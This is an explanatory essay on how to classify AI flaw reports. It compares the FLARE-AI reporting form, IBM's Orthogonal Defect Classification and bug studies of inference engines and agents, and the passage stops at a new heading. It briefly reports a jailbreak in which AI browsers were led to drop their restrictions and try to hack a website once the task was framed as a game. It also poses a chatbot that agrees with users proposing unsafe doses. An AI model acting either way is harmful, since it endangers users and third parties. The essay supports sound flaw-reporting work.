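# Classifying AI flaw reports by type, trigger, impact and root cause

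## AI flaw reports and the reasons for classifying them

An AI flaw report is a person's account of something wrong with an AI system, such as a chatbot that produces a bomb recipe or leaks a user's personal details. Users, paid testers and independent researchers send these reports to the companies that develop the systems, to public collections such as the AI Incident Database, and to security coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports of software weaknesses from the people who find them to the vendors who must fix them. Each recipient sorts its reports differently. These differences matter most to people trying to learn from many reports at once, especially when the reports concern systems from different developers.

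### Flaw, incident, hazard, vulnerability

Take an invented case. A hospital uses an AI assistant to explain discharge instructions to patients. Late in a long conversation in Portuguese, the assistant gives the wrong dose of a drug. A nurse catches the error. A fresh conversation gives the right dose. The developer later finds that the application had dropped its dosing instructions when the conversation grew too long. (A language model can take in only so much text at once, and applications often make room by discarding some of it.)

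The flaw is the condition in the application that made the wrong dose possible. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a new reporting form, defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviour of an AI system that allow a violation of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not harm has occurred. The policy against misstating doses is implied, so the hospital need not have written it down. An earlier, narrower definition in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) covered only unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design. Whether something counts as a flaw under that definition depends on what the developer wrote down about its model, and the definition excludes harmful behaviour that the developer fully expected.

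The wider sense of "flaw" has since appeared in a draft US law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw in almost the same words as Longpre and colleagues and adds that a flaw requires neither malicious intent nor harm. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill, according to Knight (2026) in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, which explains the similar wording. The committee then reported the bill favourably to the full House (House Science Committee Democrats, *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*).

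A single wrong answer does not always reveal a flaw worth reporting. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, and Cattell and colleagues point out that a report of one missed email, or even of thousands, may give the vendor little to act on beyond a small update to the training data. A report that describes an easy, repeatable way past the filter is much more useful. Developers will not accept some other errors even once, and a hospital would presumably treat wrong drug doses this way.

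An incident is a real event in which an AI system led to harm, loss or a policy violation. In the hospital example, the incident is a single conversation on one day, whereas the flaw existed beforehand and remains until someone corrects it. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, in this case an assistant that can lose its dosing instructions while patients rely on its answers. Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words, but attribute the first term to safety engineers and the second to security specialists.

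Security specialists also use "vulnerability" in a stricter sense. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, the standard public catalogue of software weaknesses, counts only weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A finding that Knight reported in July 2026 comes closer to this definition than the hospital's trouble does. The company LayerX had shown that AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, could abandon their restrictions and try to hack a website once someone got the underlying model to treat the task as a game. This weakness was a vulnerability even before anyone had used it in an attack.

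Reports and flaws do not match one to one. If a nurse and a patient's daughter separately report the same behaviour to the developer, the developer has two reports of one flaw.

People disagree most about what counts as an incident. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared existing definitions and found that some require actual harm, while others also include events that could have caused it. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event", so the hospital's wrong dose would qualify even though the nurse caught it. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls a potential danger a hazard. Under Longpre and colleagues' definition, the wrong dose is an incident because giving it violated a safety policy. Adding up incidents from these sources without checking the definitions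 would therefore combine different kinds of events.

### Fields, values and three uses

A classification scheme is a set of questions, called fields, that apply to every report. Each field has a fixed list of permitted answers, called values, and rules for choosing among them. For example, the field "What kind of harm?" might include the values "physical injury" and "financial loss". A free-text description holds far more information, but nobody can count it until a person or a program has converted it into values. The four fields that matter most here are type (what is wrong with the system), trigger (what made the flaw show up), impact (the harm done or made possible, and to whom) and root cause (why the flaw was there).

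The first use of a classification scheme is to send each report to the right team. This needs only a few categories, roughly one for each place a report can go. The evaluation organisation Transluce uses two. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, which malicious actors could exploit and which have a feasible technical fix, from behavioural flaws, which include most problems with how a model acts. The split is meant to determine how Transluce discloses a finding, not to explain why models misbehave. Transluce reports security vulnerabilities to the developer in advance, much as in conventional cybersecurity.

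A second use of classification is to help recipients decide what to fix first, based on how bad the harm is, how many people it could reach, and whether the flaw is already public. Laws sometimes set these priorities. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and fifteen days to report other serious incidents. The House Science Committee text also calls for taxonomies that help people manage and prioritise flaws.

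The remaining reason to classify reports is to learn from many of them at once which weaknesses recur, under what conditions they appear, and where in development they get missed. IBM designed Orthogonal Defect Classification in 1992 to do this for ordinary software. This kind of learning requires people to apply the same values in the same way for years, including to reports that nobody found urgent.

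A scheme that serves one of these purposes well can be nearly useless for another. Suppose a second hospital assistant also gives a wrong dose, but because its drug reference is out of date. Both reports go to the same medical safety team with the same severity and kind of harm, which is correct for routing and priority, but the two defects need entirely different repairs. Now suppose a travel company's assistant forgets its refund rules in long chats. That report goes to a different team and stays in the queue for weeks. A database sorted by harm would not group it with the report of the wrong dose in Portuguese, even though the same defect may have caused both.

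Suppose a nurse reports that an AI system gave the wrong dose. The root-cause label "Instructions lost when the conversation grew too long" is excellent for a researcher comparing a thousand reports, but it doesn't indicate that someone should call a hospital today. It is also unavailable in the first hours, when someone has to route the report and the nurse knows only that the dose was wrong. The developer finds the lost instructions later, after an investigation.

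Designers therefore have to decide what a classification is for before they list its categories. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes policy goal among the seven dimensions of its framework. Sidhu and colleagues see no problem with using several taxonomies together, since some classify why an incident happened and others what harm it did, and one repository can hold both. That seems right in principle, and it is a reason to use several separate fields rather than one long list. In practice, though, the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies and has not applied any of them to all of its incidents.

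### What the existing forms collect

In 2025, 34 authors proposed a standard report for flaws in general-purpose AI. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its contents: the system, timestamps, a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags to help set priorities. For flaws in a system's outputs, they also recommend measuring how often relevant prompts produce the bad output, which partly addresses the spam-filter problem. A new coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected, because similar systems often share the same flaw.

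The FLARE-AI paper of June 2026 followed from this work. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 prominent reporting systems and, between June and August 2025, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and the others came from incident databases, coordination bodies, safety organisations, bug bounty platforms (which pay outsiders for finding flaws) and policy or standards groups. The table gives the survey's findings on scope, categories and length. In it, "harms" are effects on people, such as economic or psychological damage, "impacts" are effects on the computer system, such as lost availability, and "tactics" are an attacker's methods.

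| Reporting system | Accepts | Categories used in the form | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | Flaws, tactics | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google AI | Vulnerabilities | Flaws | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI (Report Content) | Safety incidents | Harms | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | Flaws | 4 | 7 |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | None | 13 | 23–29 |
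| CISA (US cybersecurity agency) | Security incidents | Impacts | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | Impacts, harms | 15 | 53 |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards | Domains | 6 | 13–19 |
| Mozilla 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | Tactics | 9 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | None | 7 | 19 |
| AIAAIC | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | None | 9 | 10 |
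| OECD | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | Harms | 7 | 29 |

The forms range from 7 to 53 fields, but the disagreement over categories is a bigger obstacle to learning. Three forms sort by kind of flaw, three by kind of harm, and three have no categories, so readers must do any sorting themselves. Even two forms that both cover harm may use different lists, and Longpre and colleagues found little that would let anyone translate one list into another. A longer form doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of information. By the survey's count, the 53 fields of MITRE ATLAS, a platform focused on attacks on AI systems, cover 19 kinds of information, while the OECD's 29 fields cover 21. The OECD started with 88 candidate criteria and cut them down.

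Longpre and colleagues group the difficulties into five kinds: reporters cannot find the right channel, scopes and taxonomies conflict, forms omit details that recipients need, recipients seldom pass reports on, and there is little guidance on material that is illegal even to possess. To reproduce a fault, a developer needs to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (through a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location, but most forms have a set field only for the model's name. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.

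The experts who file reports wanted short forms and warned that long ones would put reporters off, while those who receive reports wanted detail. Academic researchers questioned whether a reporter could know that training data or hidden instructions had caused a problem, especially in a closed system.

### The FLARE-AI form

Longpre and colleagues built a form for reporting every kind of flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident. It opens with three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which later questions appear and classify the report as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard.

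This is a simple design for routing reports, but in the hospital case the result can depend heavily on the reporter's imagination. The answer to the first question is probably no, because the nurse caught the error. A reporter who sees only an accidental malfunction will also answer no to the second question and file a hazard. One who realises that an attacker could deliberately pad out a conversation until the dosing instructions disappear will answer yes and file a vulnerability.

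The open-source form has about 30 fields, six of which are required. Its list of harms draws on the one from AIAAIC, an independent repository of AI incidents and controversies, and its list of flaws draws on the "Top 10" lists of OWASP, a software security project. Organisations that adopt the form may replace either list with their own, which will make adoption easier but reports harder to compare. One submission produces a machine-readable report for several recipients, including CERT/CC, whose staff will review the reports they receive and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected vendors, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

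It is not yet known whether any of this improves flaw reporting. Security researchers tried early prototypes on real flaws they had found before, and their complaints about ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options led to changes. Those trials provide evidence about usability, but Longpre and colleagues left the effects on reporting rates and on the speed of triage (the first sorting of incoming reports) to future work. No one appears to have published such measurements by early December 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that the system was a demonstration at its launch on 1 July and delivered reports to only a few organisations. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that such schemes can face a flood of reports, many of them minor. In August an industry alliance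 proposed another reporting channel, for security incidents, agent misbehaviour and near misses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

The required fields matter more than the optional ones for learning across reports, because only the required fields will appear in every report. Longpre and colleagues list an identifier for the reporter, the system, a classification of the flaw, a description, the categories of impact and a timestamp, but not the trigger or root cause. A nurse who completed only those six fields would record which assistant gave the wrong dose, when, and what harm it could cause. Her report would include the length of the conversation only if she thought to mention it.

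## How IBM turned defect classification into measurement

Software companies had large stores of defect records long before anyone collected AI flaw reports, and around 1990 they used them in two main ways. Statisticians counted the defects found over time and fitted curves to predict how many remained. The predictions could be quite accurate, but they treated all defects alike and often came too late for developers to act on. Other teams practised causal analysis, in which people who knew the code examined defects one at a time, worked out why each had happened, and changed how they worked. IBM's version reduced errors but took a lot of labour. In *ODC for Process Measurement, Analysis and Control*, Chillarege compared using it on a large project to "studying the ocean floor with a microscope".

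Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) sits between the two. Programmers and testers answer a few multiple-choice questions about each defect, and an analyst then looks at how the answers are distributed. *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) argues that this can work. The argument has several premises, any of which could fail while the others hold.

### Recording a fix instead of an opinion

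Chillarege defines a defect as a necessary change. Once a team has settled on a requirement, a design or a piece of code, anything in it that later needs changing is a defect, even if nobody changes it. Teams therefore find many defects before anyone runs the program. He says a code inspection, in which colleagues read the code, could typically find 40% to 60% of the total.

Project managers want to know which part of the process introduces errors. Chillarege and colleagues argue that managers can't measure this by asking the programmer who corrects each defect whether it arose in the requirements, the design or the coding. To answer, the programmer has to step back from the job and speculate, and the accuracy of such speculation varies widely. The researchers regard the answers as a good opinion survey but not a measurement. The answers also refer to the stages of one company's process,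 so they mean little elsewhere, and the method fails when the process is poorly defined or changes during the project.

The programmer does know what she has just changed. Suppose she stops the hospital assistant's dosing errors by adding a check that the dosing instructions are still present whenever the application shortens a conversation. She can confidently record that a check was missing, but her colleagues might well disagree about whether the mistake began in the requirements, the design of the shortening step or its code.

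This approach needs an extra step because "missing check" doesn't name a stage of development. Someone has to work out which stages tend to produce missing checks and which should catch them. Chillarege and colleagues would do this once for a whole process, instead of leaving every programmer to do it for every defect.

The premise is plausible, but the 1992 paper doesn't test it. Nobody asked programmers both questions about the same defects and compared the accuracy of the answers. Later studies provide some evidence by testing whether different people classify the same defect the same way.

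### Eight types and two conditions

The field that records the fix is called defect type. In 1992 it had eight values.

| Type | What the programmer corrects |
|---|---|
| Function | A significant capability, a user or product interface, or a global data structure; the correction should require a formal design change |
| Interface | The way a component interacts with other components, modules or device drivers |
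| Checking | Missing or faulty validation of data before the program uses it |
| Assignment | A few lines of code, such as those that set initial values |
| Timing/serialization | The management of shared or real-time resources, such as a missing lock |
| Build/package/merge | Mistakes in library systems, version control or the management of changes |
| Documentation | Publications or maintenance notes |
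| Algorithm | The efficiency or correctness of a task, where no design change is necessary |

For each type, the programmer also notes whether something was missing or incorrect. Whether a defect is classed as "function" or "algorithm" depends on whether fixing it requires a formal design change, so a company without formal designs would find the two types harder to distinguish.

Chillarege and colleagues set three requirements for such a list. Exactly one value should fit each defect, which is what they mean by "orthogonal". The same values should apply in every phase, from design review to customer use, so that phases can be compared. They should also apply to any product. A short list helps meet these requirements because people can tell a few options apart more reliably than many.

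The paper then states a "necessary" and a "sufficient" condition. The necessary condition is that the classes relate to the development process in a way that explains the product's progress through it. In Chillarege's simpler account, the mix of types has to change as the product matures. If function defects made up a fifth of the total at every stage, the label might still describe each defect correctly, but an analyst could not use it to tell which stage the product had reached.

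The sufficient condition is that the values together cover every part of the process that someone wants to draw conclusions about. If the list had no value for packaging mistakes, people could not detect a packaging problem by classifying more defects. Chillarege compares this to locating a chair in a room by its distance from two walls and the ceiling. Without the distance from the ceiling, the chair's height is unknown.

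These terms are stronger than the paper can justify. Meeting both conditions does not prove that a diagnosis will be correct, so the case for ODC depends more on its pilots. Chillarege and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee in advance that a list is sufficient. They proposed trying a list, checking its conclusions against what people knew about the project, and revising it. Their first pilot used five types: function, initialization, checking, assignment and documentation. They expanded the list to eight while working with an IBM programming laboratory, partly because large projects needed a type for build problems and the first pilot's software had no concurrent tasks that could produce timing errors.

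### Eight fields, completed at two moments

The 1992 paper focused on a defect's type and its trigger, the condition that made the defect surface. It treated severity and customer impact as measures of effect. IBM later settled on eight fields. Its training slides, *正交缺陷分类方法、应用和流程* ("Orthogonal defect classification: methods, applications and process"), divide them between the tester who submits a defect and the developer who responds to it. The descriptions below mostly follow Huber's *A Comparison of IBM’s Orthogonal Defect Classification to Hewlett Packard’s Defect Origins* (1999).

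| Field | When someone fills it in | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Opening | The kind of review or test under way when the defect appeared |
| Trigger | Opening | The condition that had to exist for the defect to surface |
| Impact | Opening | The effect on the customer if nobody had found the defect |
| Target | Closing | The work product that the developer corrected: requirements, design or code |
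| Type | Closing | The nature of the correction |
| Qualifier | Closing | Whether something was missing, incorrect or unnecessary |
| Source | Closing | The origin of the faulty design or code, such as in-house or outsourced work |
| Age | Closing | The history of the faulty part, such as new code or an earlier repair |

The fields are divided according to what each person can know. A tester can say what she was doing when the program crashed, but no one knows what kind of correction is needed until someone has made it. In the hospital case, the nurse could report an impact and perhaps part of a trigger, and the developer would have to fill in the five closing fields later.

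Even IBM changed its definition of "type". When Huber ran a classification workshop at Hewlett-Packard, "type" meant the specific problem. A year later, IBM defined it as the nature of the correction, which is closer to the 1992 argument. Other users have changed the values to suit their software. *Contemporary COBOL* (2021), a study of defects in programs written in an old business language, added "corrupted data" to the qualifier field because it often causes trouble in COBOL projects. Such changes can make a scheme more useful for a particular project, but they weaken the claim that one list serves every product.

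### Reading the distribution

Once a team has classified its defects, an analyst calculates each type's share of the defects found in each phase. When design comes before coding, most function defects should appear early, and very few should remain by system test, the final stage, which imitates the customer's environment. Assignment defects should peak when programmers test individual units, and interface defects when they join the units together. Timing defects should become more common late, when the software first runs on the real hardware. If the mix at system test looks like the mix expected at unit test, the product probably entered system test too soon.

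Chillarege and colleagues give examples of healthy and unhealthy patterns. In one project, the shares of function and interface defects fell between the high-level and low-level design reviews, while the share of algorithm defects rose, as expected when reviewers turn to finer detail. In another project, which looked less healthy, interface defects dominated both function test, where testers check each feature, and system test. Testers found few function defects during function test, although that is its purpose, and assignment defects that inspectors or unit testers should have caught were still increasing.

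The fullest example is an operating system component with several tens of thousands of lines of code. In a later account, Chillarege divides the component's testing into four periods of 200 days. Testing found about 800 defects, almost half of them in the last period, when the product should have been becoming more stable. Managers noticed the surge midway through that period and knew they needed more people to test and repair the component, but the defect count alone didn't show them what those people should do.

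The researchers went back and classified a sample of defects from each period into five types. Function defects made up 10% to 20% of the sample in the first period, 25% in the second, about 30% in the third and almost half in the last. Some increase was expected in the third period because function testing took place then, but the final increase was surprising because missing capabilities should be rare by system test. If the samples were representative, the last period contained close to 200 function defects, compared with at most about 130 in the three earlier periods together.

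This pattern suggests a problem in the design, so Chillarege and colleagues recommend a new design review or inspection instead of more intensive testing. The project's history fits their diagnosis. According to Chillarege, the project had slipped by several releases, key people had left, new people had revived it, and the requirements had kept changing.

The pilot shows that a simple classification can recover a component's history that someone would otherwise have to reconstruct from 800 defect reports. It is weaker evidence that the method would have given a useful warning, because the researchers chose the component knowing it had gone badly and did not report how often successful projects show the same rise. They also classified the defects afterwards, so the pilot did not test the premise about programmers recording their own fixes.

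### From a pattern to a recommendation

IBM wanted to automate some of this reasoning. For each defect type, Chillarege and colleagues listed the stages that should detect it, then built a tree of possible outcomes. Function defects should appear mainly at high-level design inspection and function test. The tree also includes system test, the next stage. At each stage, an analyst records whether there were too many function defects (high) or too few (low), which gives eight possible paths.

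In one path (high, low, high), design inspection finds many function defects, function test finds few, and system test finds many again. The low result at function test could mean that the team had repaired the design or that the testers had missed the remaining problems. The high result at system test makes the second explanation much more likely. Chillarege and colleagues infer that the design is still faulty and that function test probably did a poor job, and they recommend overhauling that test. If system test had also found few function defects, the more natural reading would be that the team had corrected the design after the inspection.

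The inference depends on what counts as a high share, which the paper leaves to experience. Shares can also mislead because they always add up to 100%. If better code inspection halves the number of assignment defects, the share of function defects rises even though the design is no worse. Analysts therefore need the counts as well. In the operating-system pilot, the total number of defects and the function share both rose, so the share did not rise merely because other defects fell.

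A company can use trigger distributions to judge its testing. It compares the conditions that expose defects in its own tests with those that expose defects for customers.

### What classification costs

Chillarege and colleagues found that classifying a defect took between less than a minute and four minutes of extra time, depending on the tracking system, and they describe the work as about a dozen keystrokes. *ODC Properties* (Chillarege, 2010) gives two to five minutes. At four minutes each, classifying all 800 defects in the pilot component would have taken about 53 hours, spread over more than two years.

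These figures are for defects that the programmer has already diagnosed and corrected. They also exclude changes to tools, analysis of the results, and training, which took about three hours in some of IBM's classes. Huber reports that a full ODC programme often needs at least one full-time person per project. An AI developer could therefore expect the form to take little time to complete, but would also need someone to interpret the results. Diagnosis may take far more effort than either if the developer would not otherwise have investigated the flaw.

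### The Hewlett-Packard and IEEE alternatives

In 1986 Hewlett-Packard's Software Metrics Council devised a three-field scheme based on the question that IBM rejected. *Hewlett-Packard's Fault Classification* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) describes "origin" as the place where the fault entered the product. Huber defines it as the first activity in which someone could have prevented the defect. "Type" names the responsible area within that origin, such as data definition within design. "Mode" records whether something was missing, unclear, wrong or changed, or could have been done in a better way.

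Huber compared the two schemes on firmware for a line of LaserJet printers. In a three-hour workshop, 22 engineers classified 93 high-priority defects under ODC. Later, 85 of those defects were also classified under Hewlett-Packard's scheme.

| Work product or origin | ODC target (93 defects) | Hewlett-Packard origin (85 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements or specification | 2% | 8% |
| Design | 12% | 63% |
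| Code | 86% | 29% |

According to Huber, the engineers fixed most of the defects by changing the code, although better design could have prevented them, so both columns can be accurate. A manager who read only the ODC targets might send programmers on a coding course, while one who read only the origins would improve the design work.

This is a problem for IBM's approach, though comparing target with origin exaggerates it. ODC uses a defect's type, not its target, to infer which phase needs attention. Even so, only 7% of the defects were function defects, the type most closely associated with high-level design, while about 70% were algorithm and checking defects. Hewlett-Packard's "design" category covers details such as error checking and data definitions, so it may contain many defects that ODC would assign to later phases. Nobody had an independent record of where the errors began, and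 Huber, who favours the Hewlett-Packard scheme, does not say who did the second classification. The comparison cannot settle which scheme was right, but it does show that the wording of one field can reverse the apparent lesson from the same defects.

The Hewlett-Packard scheme also weights defects by the cost of correcting them. Huber's example gives a specification defect a weight of 14.25, a design defect 6.25 and a coding defect 2.5, because changing the specification usually means changing the design and code too. With these weights, specification defects rose from 8% to 18% of the total and coding defects fell from 29% to 13%.

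The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, or IEEE (2010), tried a looser approach in its revised standard 1044 for classifying software anomalies. The standard requires 18 pieces of information about each defect and 20 about each failure, kept in separate records. A defect is an imperfection in a work product, while a failure is an event in which the system doesn't do what it should. One defect can cause many failures, much as one AI flaw can cause many incidents.

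The required fields include "insertion activity", the stage at which the defect entered the product, so IEEE too kept the question that IBM considered a matter of opinion. In this edition, IEEE stopped prescribing values and gave only examples, so that organisations could adapt the standard to their own processes. As a result, two companies can both comply and still produce records that no one can combine. IEEE made the standard inactive in March 2020. Wagner wrote in *Defect Classification and Defect Types Revisited* that none of the three schemes had become common practice by 2008.

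### Does a type point to the same phase everywhere?

Stephen Kan, who wrote a standard textbook on software quality, doubted the link between defect type and project phase on which ODC depends. According to Wagner, Kan objected that this link is still an open question and that the distribution of types also depends on a company's processes and maturity. A large share of function defects might indicate a weak design at one company but be normal at another.

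Chillarege and colleagues had already conceded in their 1992 paper that recording fixes requires calibration. Each process needs its own expected distribution, which takes time to set up. Until then, they suggest following the trend within a project to see whether it moves in the right direction. In their own data, the older of two IBM database products in customer use had a smaller share of function defects, so relying on a single benchmark would be risky.

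Idaho National Laboratory's *Defect Types (ODC)* tabulates several thousand defects by the activity that found them. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| Type | Design review (375 defects) | Code inspection (2,292) | Testing (2,464) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 24% | 16% | 10% |
| Algorithm | 15% | 53% | 52% |
| Interface | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Assignment | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Timing | 3% | 1% | 1% |

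The share of function defects falls steadily across the phases, as the theory predicts. The share of timing defects is largest in design review, although Chillarege and colleagues expected them to become more common in system test. The share of assignment defects hardly changes. The table combines all kinds of testing, so it could hide a peak at one stage. Still, the link between type and phase looks much firmer for function defects than for the other types, and the best-known pilot relied on function defects.

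Calibration is reasonable for a company comparing its new projects with its old ones, although a company with consistently poor design reviews could come to treat their results as normal. It helps less with comparisons between companies. If each company has its own baseline, the raw shares are not comparable, and the analyst needs to know how far each company has departed from its own expected pattern.

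### What an AI scheme would have to satisfy

Researchers already apply ODC types to code written by AI. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses them to make a language model plant a wide range of bugs in test programs, because the model otherwise tends to produce mostly checking errors. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) translates the warnings of automatic code checkers into ODC types to compare human and AI programming across languages. Both are sensible uses of a common vocabulary. But Chillarege distinguishes a measurement system from a mere taxonomy, and a scheme for AI flaws must do more than provide shared terms to count as measurement.

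Someone has to identify and record the correction, preferably the person who made it. The nurse cannot do this, and neither can most outside researchers. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of bugs in software agents built on language models, the annotators needed an "Unknown" label for bugs when they could not determine which component was responsible. Even developers may struggle when the correction is retraining a model, because they know which examples they added but may not know what had been wrong.

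Each flaw would have to fit exactly one value on the list, and the values would have to keep the same meaning across models, products and years. Each value would also have to correspond to work that someone can change, such as selecting training data, training the model, building the application around it, or testing before release. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) suggests that classifying AI flaws this way is at an early stage. It based its categories on ODC's defect types but found too little evidence to sort individual bugs reliably by causes specific to AI. To find out whether a rise in one type points to one of these activities, developers would need pilots on systems whose problems they already understand, and preferably on some without serious problems. Each developer would then need its own baseline.

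ODC also relies on people recording most of the defects they find. When they don't, the distribution reflects their recording habits. Huber suspected this at Hewlett-Packard, where unit testing accounted for only about 13% of the defects with a classified activity and trigger. Public AI flaw reports are much more selective. A news story about wrong drug doses could prompt hundreds of reports in a week even if the assistant hasn't changed. A developer can reduce the distortion by counting distinct flaws instead of reports and by separating flaws found in its own tests from those outsiders report, but it still won't know about flaws that nobody reported.

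## Type, or what is wrong with the system

IBM's programmers could name a defect's type because they had just corrected it. AI developers can often do the same, since much of an AI product is ordinary software. This is harder when the flaw is in what a model has learned, and developers have no type to record when nobody corrects the flaw.

### Where recording the fix works and where it fails

A language model runs inside an inference engine, a program that loads the model onto the hardware, passes it the user's text and returns its output. A developer of one such engine, vLLM, answered a bug report with a change described as "avoid allocating a CUDA context for every GPU". A CUDA context is the working space that a program sets up on a graphics chip. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, read the changed code and concluded that the engine's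 resource manager had made a faulty allocation. IBM's argument holds here, because the correction showed them what was wrong and they did not need to know why someone had written the code that way.

Some wrong answers also come from errors in ordinary code. Another vLLM bug altered a model's output because of an error in the engine's implementation of RoPE, a calculation that encodes each word's position in a text. The model itself was fine, though users would probably have blamed it. A programmer could correct the calculation and record the type with confidence.

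Suppose a health chatbot has learned to agree with users who propose unsafe doses. One developer retrains the model on examples of polite disagreement. Another adds a filter that blocks answers containing dangerous doses, and a third changes the hidden instructions so that the model checks every dose it mentions. Each fix might work. But if each developer takes the type from the correction, the same flaw is labeled a training-data defect at one company, a missing check at another and an instruction defect at the third, and none of these labels identifies the fault.

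Programmers work around faults in ordinary software too, for example by adding a check that stops bad data without repairing the code that generates it. ODC can still work despite some workarounds, as long as most corrections are made where the fault is. A learned behaviour may have no faulty line to repair, so almost every correction is a kind of workaround.

*Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines 546 defects in 100 open-source applications. In one case, a user gave the chatbot ChatIQ an invitation to discuss a work plan, then asked about the meeting. The chatbot added an annual gathering and a training plan for new employees, although the invitation mentioned neither. Shao and colleagues note that a clear instruction to answer from the file would make such inventions rarer, though developers might easily blame the model. The instructions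 are therefore a good place to intervene, but this does not prove that they were at fault, since a better model might have answered correctly without the change.

Some flaws are never fixed. A developer may consider a flaw too rare to matter, find that every remedy makes the model worse at something else, or retire the model before anyone investigates. These flaws still count as defects under Chillarege's definition, but they have no correction from which to determine their type.

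Researchers usually leave such cases out. Liu and colleagues excluded reports that were still open, because these often lack clear information about the cause. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, accepted only incidents with a documented root-cause analysis. Both rules make sense for building a list of categories, but the resulting percentages describe only diagnosed problems, and learned behaviours are probably rarer among those than among all flaws.

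### Classifying by observed behaviour

One alternative is to classify flaws by what the system visibly did, for example "gave a wrong dose" or "revealed an address". The reporter can do this on the first day without access to the code, and it works for flaws that nobody ever explains. But unrelated faults can produce the same behaviour.

Liu and colleagues collected closed bug reports for five inference engines up to December 2024, drew a random sample for each engine, and removed feature requests and user mistakes. That left 929 bugs. Two researchers developed categories using half of the bugs, then independently classified the other half and needed no new categories. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level) of 0.927 for symptoms and 0.873 for causes. The analysis took more than 500 hours.

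They recorded six symptoms and 28 causes as separate fields. Their "root causes" are mostly types. For instance, "incorrect tokenization" describes a fault in how the engine split text into units, not why a programmer got it wrong. The table shows how their five broad groups of causes relate to the two most common symptoms. A bug with several causes or symptoms counts more than once.

| Group of causes | Crash | Unexpected output | Other symptoms |
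|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality, such as a faulty algorithm | 245 | 88 | 101 |
| Environment, such as an incompatible chip or library | 237 | 15 | 50 |
| Configuration, such as mismatched settings | 153 | 26 | 65 |
| Input and output processing | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Management of memory and other resources | 22 | 3 | 12 |

It is hard to tell the type of fault from a crash. Functionality and environment faults each cause a little over a third of crashes, and configuration faults cause most of the rest. Unexpected output is a better clue, since functionality faults cause about 60% of cases, but a team that always assumed a faulty algorithm would still be wrong about two times in five. These figures cover only faults in the engine. In a complete product, the model, its instructions and its reference documents can also produce strange output.

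*When Agents Fail*, a study of software agents, supports the same conclusion. Its annotators labelled 1,268 forum posts and code snippets, with separate fields for type, root cause, effect and component. They found effects easier to judge from a system's output than types or causes. Some effects did suggest which component contained the bug. It was the planning component in two thirds of cases where an agent got stuck in an endless loop, and the memory component in 53% of cases where an agent forgot earlier parts of a conversation. These patterns can help a developer find a bug, but they are a poor basis for a permanent label.

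The available record also affects what people can classify. The annotators could not determine the effect of 27% of the bugs they took from GitHub, where programmers describe their changes, compared with 7% of those from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, where people describe their problems. Programmers who describe a repair may not mention what the user saw, and users who report a problem don't identify the fault behind it. This supports IBM's practice of filling in some fields when a report arrives and others when someone closes it.

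The researchers also built an AI agent to assign the labels automatically. On posts from a third forum, its labels matched the human ones 39.4% of the time when it had only the original question, and 59.3% when it also had the replies that solved the problem. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a current model would probably do better in both conditions. But the gain from adding the replies suggests that the difficulty is partly due to information missing from the first report, which a better classifier cannot recover.

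The type and root cause fields sometimes hold nearly the same information. The agent study has a type called "argument bug", for wrong inputs to a software function, and a root cause called "invalid API arguments", which means much the same. Someone who fills in both describes the fault twice without explaining what caused it.

### Classifying by faulty component

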